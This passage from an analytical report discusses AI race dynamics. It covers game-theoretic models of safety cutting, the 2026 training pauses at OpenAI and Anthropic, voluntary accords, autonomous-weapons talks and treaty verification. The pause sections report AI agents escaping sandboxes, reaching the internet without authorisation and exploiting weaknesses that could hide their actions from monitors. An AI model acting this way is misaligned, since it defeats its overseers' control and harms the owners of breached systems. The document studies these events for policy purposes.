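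Many organisations are slow to install existing repairs. Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats* reported in April that companies were at risk mainly because they had failed to update their systems or take basic precautions. Early access for a few large software makers does not change this, and attackers can study a published repair to learn what it fixed. Some old systems can't receive repairs at all. For them r is zero, and an attacker that finds 90 of 100 flaws can still use all 90. Haigh advises replacing such systems or taking them offline, and assuming until then that someone may already have broken in.

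## Can an AI race be slowed or steered: models, pauses and agreements

Organisations that need months to repair old software would be safer if AI capabilities arrived more slowly. But a developer that slows down may be overtaken by another. Researchers were modelling this problem years before the current AI boom.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

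A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so a small cut in safety can decide the race.

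If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach s = 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff to about 0.24, and so would a return to 0.6. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both chose complete safety.

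For n teams, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the races that the team would have won anyway, which are a share 1/n of the total. Gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

s = µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

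Halving the hostility in the two-team example removes the risk. A team that loses to a careful rival still receives 0.5, so complete safety has an expected payoff of 0.75, and cutting safety to 0.9 would lower the payoff to about 0.74. Adding teams raises the risk, to 80 per cent with five teams at e = 1, because a team that expects to win only one race in five loses little by making its own AI more dangerous.

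The result also depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To draw level, the runner-up would have to set its own safety at s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

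| Risk of disaster when µ = 1 | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

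These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one race and one winner, and no team can stop or make an agreement. Real developers release new models every few months and can learn from failures short of disaster. But they do face a trade-off between safety and speed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Developers also publish test scores with each release, so today's race is closer to the public-information case than to the safer one.

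Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They also thought teams might do better to keep their progress secret when hostility is high, though they admitted that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* argues against an American race to superintelligence from the same assumptions usually used to justify one. One, which the dominance doctrine shares, is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

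If both assumptions are true, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Either might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals failed to see what was at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could try to hide the project, but the project would probably be too large. The rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States could lose. In the model above, the leader also takes the fewest precautions when the race is close.

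Even if nobody attacks, an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it if its makers lost control. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is when control would be hardest. Whoever controlled it would also gain so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive.

The paper concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose each country values the outcomes as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

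| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better when p is above 50 per cent. If racing alone were worth 2.9 instead of 2, a country would need to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth 4, racing would be better whatever the value of p, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

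The conclusion therefore depends on how bad it would be to race alone and win. Someone who thinks controlling superintelligence is a manageable engineering problem, and that a rival would not dare to attack, will value that outcome above 3. History gives some support to both views on whether a rival would attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but did not, while Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

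The paper's criticism also applies only to people who accept its two assumptions. The paper acknowledges that the more common view in Washington was that the United States should keep a general technological lead, which does not have to include a race to superintelligence.

### The case for staying ahead

People who want the United States to lead in AI usually assume that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued in an essay for a 2025 RAND collection that leading in AI brings security. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

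The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this case some support. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the level of hostility between developers (Δ/e). At full hostility, a leader with a lead of 0.1 has a 90 per cent chance of its AI causing a disaster, while a lead of 0.8 reduces the chance to 20 per cent. A developer that is far ahead can therefore be more careful, as Aschenbrenner argued about the United States. However, the formula assumes that the leader already has its lead, and if both sides spend more to get ahead, the gap may not change.

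*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argued against giving up safety rules to protect a country's lead. Abiri pointed out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argued that a lead lasting only months does not justify permanently weaker safeguards. He added that good rules often impose little burden or even help innovation, and that deregulation makes a country less secure by spreading tools for disinformation, hacking and biological weapons.

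His figure for the gap comes from test scores, which do not measure who has more chips or better military applications. Fast diffusion also weakens part of his argument, because a country that regulates its laboratories well will still face dangerous capabilities developed elsewhere.

The evidence on how much safeguards burden developers is mixed. Abiri relies partly on research into environmental rules, which on the whole found small effects on competitiveness. AI safeguards may be a heavier burden. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it was tightening security after weak safeguards had led to an incident that also interrupted research.

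### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

The pauses of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether leading developers can slow down. They followed incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acted outside their limits, including the July attack on Hugging Face.

Immediately after that attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

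OpenAI separately slowed work on Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. On 7 August the company said Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "Critical", and it then paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large training run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

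Anthropic's pauses were narrower than some headlines implied. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described three cases, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside contractor had misconfigured a test. On 4 August AISI, the British testing institute, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic then paused training unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in more detail that the company paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, along with outside cyber tests and, briefly, its own cyber tests.

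OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used.

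| Developer and trigger | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Training resumed with more monitoring and isolation |
| OpenAI, test results for Astra in August | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Varied by task | Astra's release began on 3 September |
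| Anthropic, incidents reported on 30 July and 4 August | Outside cyber tests; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training | Most training had resumed by the end of August |
| OpenAI, internet access by a research model in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI, test results for GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Public release | Permanently, for that version | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

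OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised and did not communicate well enough about the work it had done (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). Its replacement arrived two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release, depending on the intended day in October. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the replacement is the company's first public model to reach the "High" level for speeding up AI development.

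### Restraint or delay

Nearly everything in the table is delay rather than restraint by the standard used for weapons that states gave up. Neither company has abandoned a capability, and OpenAI withheld only one model, which it replaced with a stronger one within two months.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would judge the pauses differently. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that pacing does not mean a fixed delay. By that standard, an 11-day pause that fixes a real flaw would be more useful than six idle months. OpenAI's pauses achieved something in this sense, since the company found flaws it had not known about and cut its training systems off from the internet.

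Outsiders can confirm only part of this. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

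Most of the pauses also served the companies' own interests. A developer whose agents break into other firms' systems faces lawsuits, official investigations and lost customers, so it has reasons to stop unrelated to slowing a race. The August slowdown of Astra and the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 are better evidence of restraint because OpenAI acted on test results, before the models had caused any known harm outside the company. But it began releasing Astra less than four weeks after its first warning. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the world's most intelligent and said all paying ChatGPT users would get access within days.

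Anthropic's policy suggests how competition limits such decisions. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's conditions for developing stronger models, committed it to pausing if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic had always kept the right to change the policy. It did so in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while less careful ones went ahead. In the two-team model, too, safety depends on the size of the lead.

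Anthropic paused some of its training six months after weakening the pledge, so it could evidently stop for a few weeks without the pledge. A binding promise would matter more if a pause had to last for months while rivals released better models. None of the pauses in 2026 lasted long enough to show what either company would do in that situation. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after its chief executive called for the industry to pace itself. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, while OpenAI's training was still suspended.

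### Slowing everything, or changing the order

Slowing AI delays every capability, while steering it changes the order in which capabilities arrive, so that safeguards and defences come before the dangers they address. Slowing everything can make matters worse.

Suppose developers will reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and have a reliable safeguard against it in 18, which leaves six months of exposure. If everyone works at half speed, the capability arrives after 24 months and the safeguard after 36, so the exposure doubles to a year. If developers instead delay only the capability by six months, or move enough researchers onto the safeguard to finish it in 12, there is no exposure.

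The result changes if the safeguard depends on people outside the laboratories. Hospitals that need 18 months to replace old software will need that long however fast AI research moves. If the laboratories work at half speed, the hospitals have six months to spare. A general slowdown therefore helps most when institutions are the slowest part of the defence, and least when AI research is.

The pauses involved some steering. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments before other research. It also gave a small group of testers first access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. This repeats the defender-first approach of Project Glasswing. But von Neumann's warning that useful and harmful techniques lie close together also applies here. Researchers often cannot test a safeguard without a model capable of defeating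 it, so they may have to build the dangerous capability first.

### Letters, an accord and a dialogue

"Pacing the Frontier", a public letter, appeared in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei took up the phrase in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whether or not other companies did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

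Inviting outside evaluators is the easiest of these steps because a company can do it without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could tell others whether a company is keeping its promises. Coordinating the pace of development is harder and legally risky, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break American antitrust law unless the government approves.

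President Trump opposed slowing AI development, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promising a few days later never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

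The accord could still influence companies' behaviour, because an auditor who finds that a company has ignored its own rules can embarrass it, and investors may care. But a promise to control development internally doesn't limit how capable the models become or how soon they appear. The accord could therefore help steer an AI race rather than slow it, but only if the auditors are independent and companies act on their findings.

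The United States and China also began to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange was due by November. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit weapons, and both arsenals kept changing, but it let leaders explain an accident before the other side reacted. An AI incident channel could be useful in the same way if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's systems without orders from its own government.

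In the trust dilemma, talks help if they raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Trump's public refusal to slow down works against this, because a Chinese official who believed him would have to put p, the chance of American restraint, close to zero.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have negotiated for much longer about weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. Most of these talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which governments added the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

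The convention's review conference met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The month before, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of the year.

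On 21 November the conference agreed to a weaker mandate, under which a group of government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The final text avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the result.

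Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible. Campaigners saw it as another two years lost. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

Timing matters here, as it did for blinding lasers, because a weapon gains defenders once armies have adopted it. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. In Ukraine, making self-steering drones choose their own targets would mostly require a change of software, and jamming gives both armies a reason to make it. By 2028 the experts may be writing rules for a weapon that several armies depend on.

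The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This is easier to accept than a complete ban because it would still allow autonomous missile defences, which armed forces value highly. But a line between permitted and forbidden uses of the same machine is harder to police than a total ban, as the rules for submarines showed.

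States that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. States did this in 1997 with anti-personnel landmines, after talks under the same convention had produced restrictions but no ban. The landmine treaty gained more than 160 members, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could create a norm and influence smaller armies, but the countries that now object would remain outside it.

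### What inspectors would have to observe

Any agreement to limit frontier AI would need a way to check compliance, such as inspecting chips, training runs or deployment. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that verification could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, conditions under which verification has worked before. The events of 2026 make this doubtful, because the model that OpenAI rated "Critical" in hacking is the same one it sells to ChatGPT subscribers for filling in forms and building spreadsheets.

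Chips are the easiest part to check. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre needs so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find it. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and compare the total with manufacturers' sales. They could then estimate a country's computing capacity, but not how it was being used, since the same chips can train new models or run existing ones for customers.

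A limit on training therefore requires knowing how the chips were used. The computing in a training run is

operations = chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that rate, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Under a treaty that limited each training run to 10²⁶ operations, these chips would reach the limit in 29 days. Inspectors who visited twice a year could miss the whole run, so they would need continuous records from the chips and a way to verify that nobody had altered them. A developer might also divide one run among several sites, or record part of it as computing done for customers.

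A fixed limit also becomes less effective as methods improve. If developers need half as much computing each year for the same result, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth of that in three years. The 29-day run would then need only 12,500 of the same chips, which would fit in a much smaller site that is easier to hide. The treaty would have to lower its limit regularly, and governments would have to agree each time.

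Deployment is easier to observe than development, at least when a company sells its model. Anyone can buy access and test what the model can do, and a rival government would soon notice a new product with millions of users. Cold War treaties also relied on what could be seen from outside, because satellites could photograph missile silos but not the work inside a laboratory. AI development is harder to observe because, like work on biological weapons, it happens indoors and can use the same methods as legitimate research. It also produces a file that can be copied.

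Development and deployment are also harder to separate for AI than they were for missiles. A missile in a research centre does nothing for its country, whereas a company can immediately use an unreleased model for its own research, as Anthropic does when Claude leads part of its AI development. Inspectors who checked only public products would miss this use. Autonomous weapons create the opposite difficulty, because they can be deployed openly while the software that determines whether a person must approve each attack stays hidden.

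Even a developer with full access to its systems can fail to see what those systems are doing. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, and it was still reviewing its models' past activity. A foreign inspector would know much less than OpenAI's staff and would have to suspect that the company was concealing something.

Inspection that reassures a rival may also expose secrets, as it threatened to do on the seabed. Armstrong and colleagues add that teams may take more risks when they learn how close their competitors are. Their model covers knowledge of capability, but not what would happen if teams could observe and enforce one another's precautions. If they could, the two teams in the first example could agree on complete safety and double their expected payoff. Inspectors would therefore do best to report whether a developer had kept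 to the agreed limits and safeguards, without publishing how capable its models were. Evaluators working inside a company could do this if they kept its results confidential. Nothing Washington and Beijing announced in September would let either country send evaluators into the other's laboratories.
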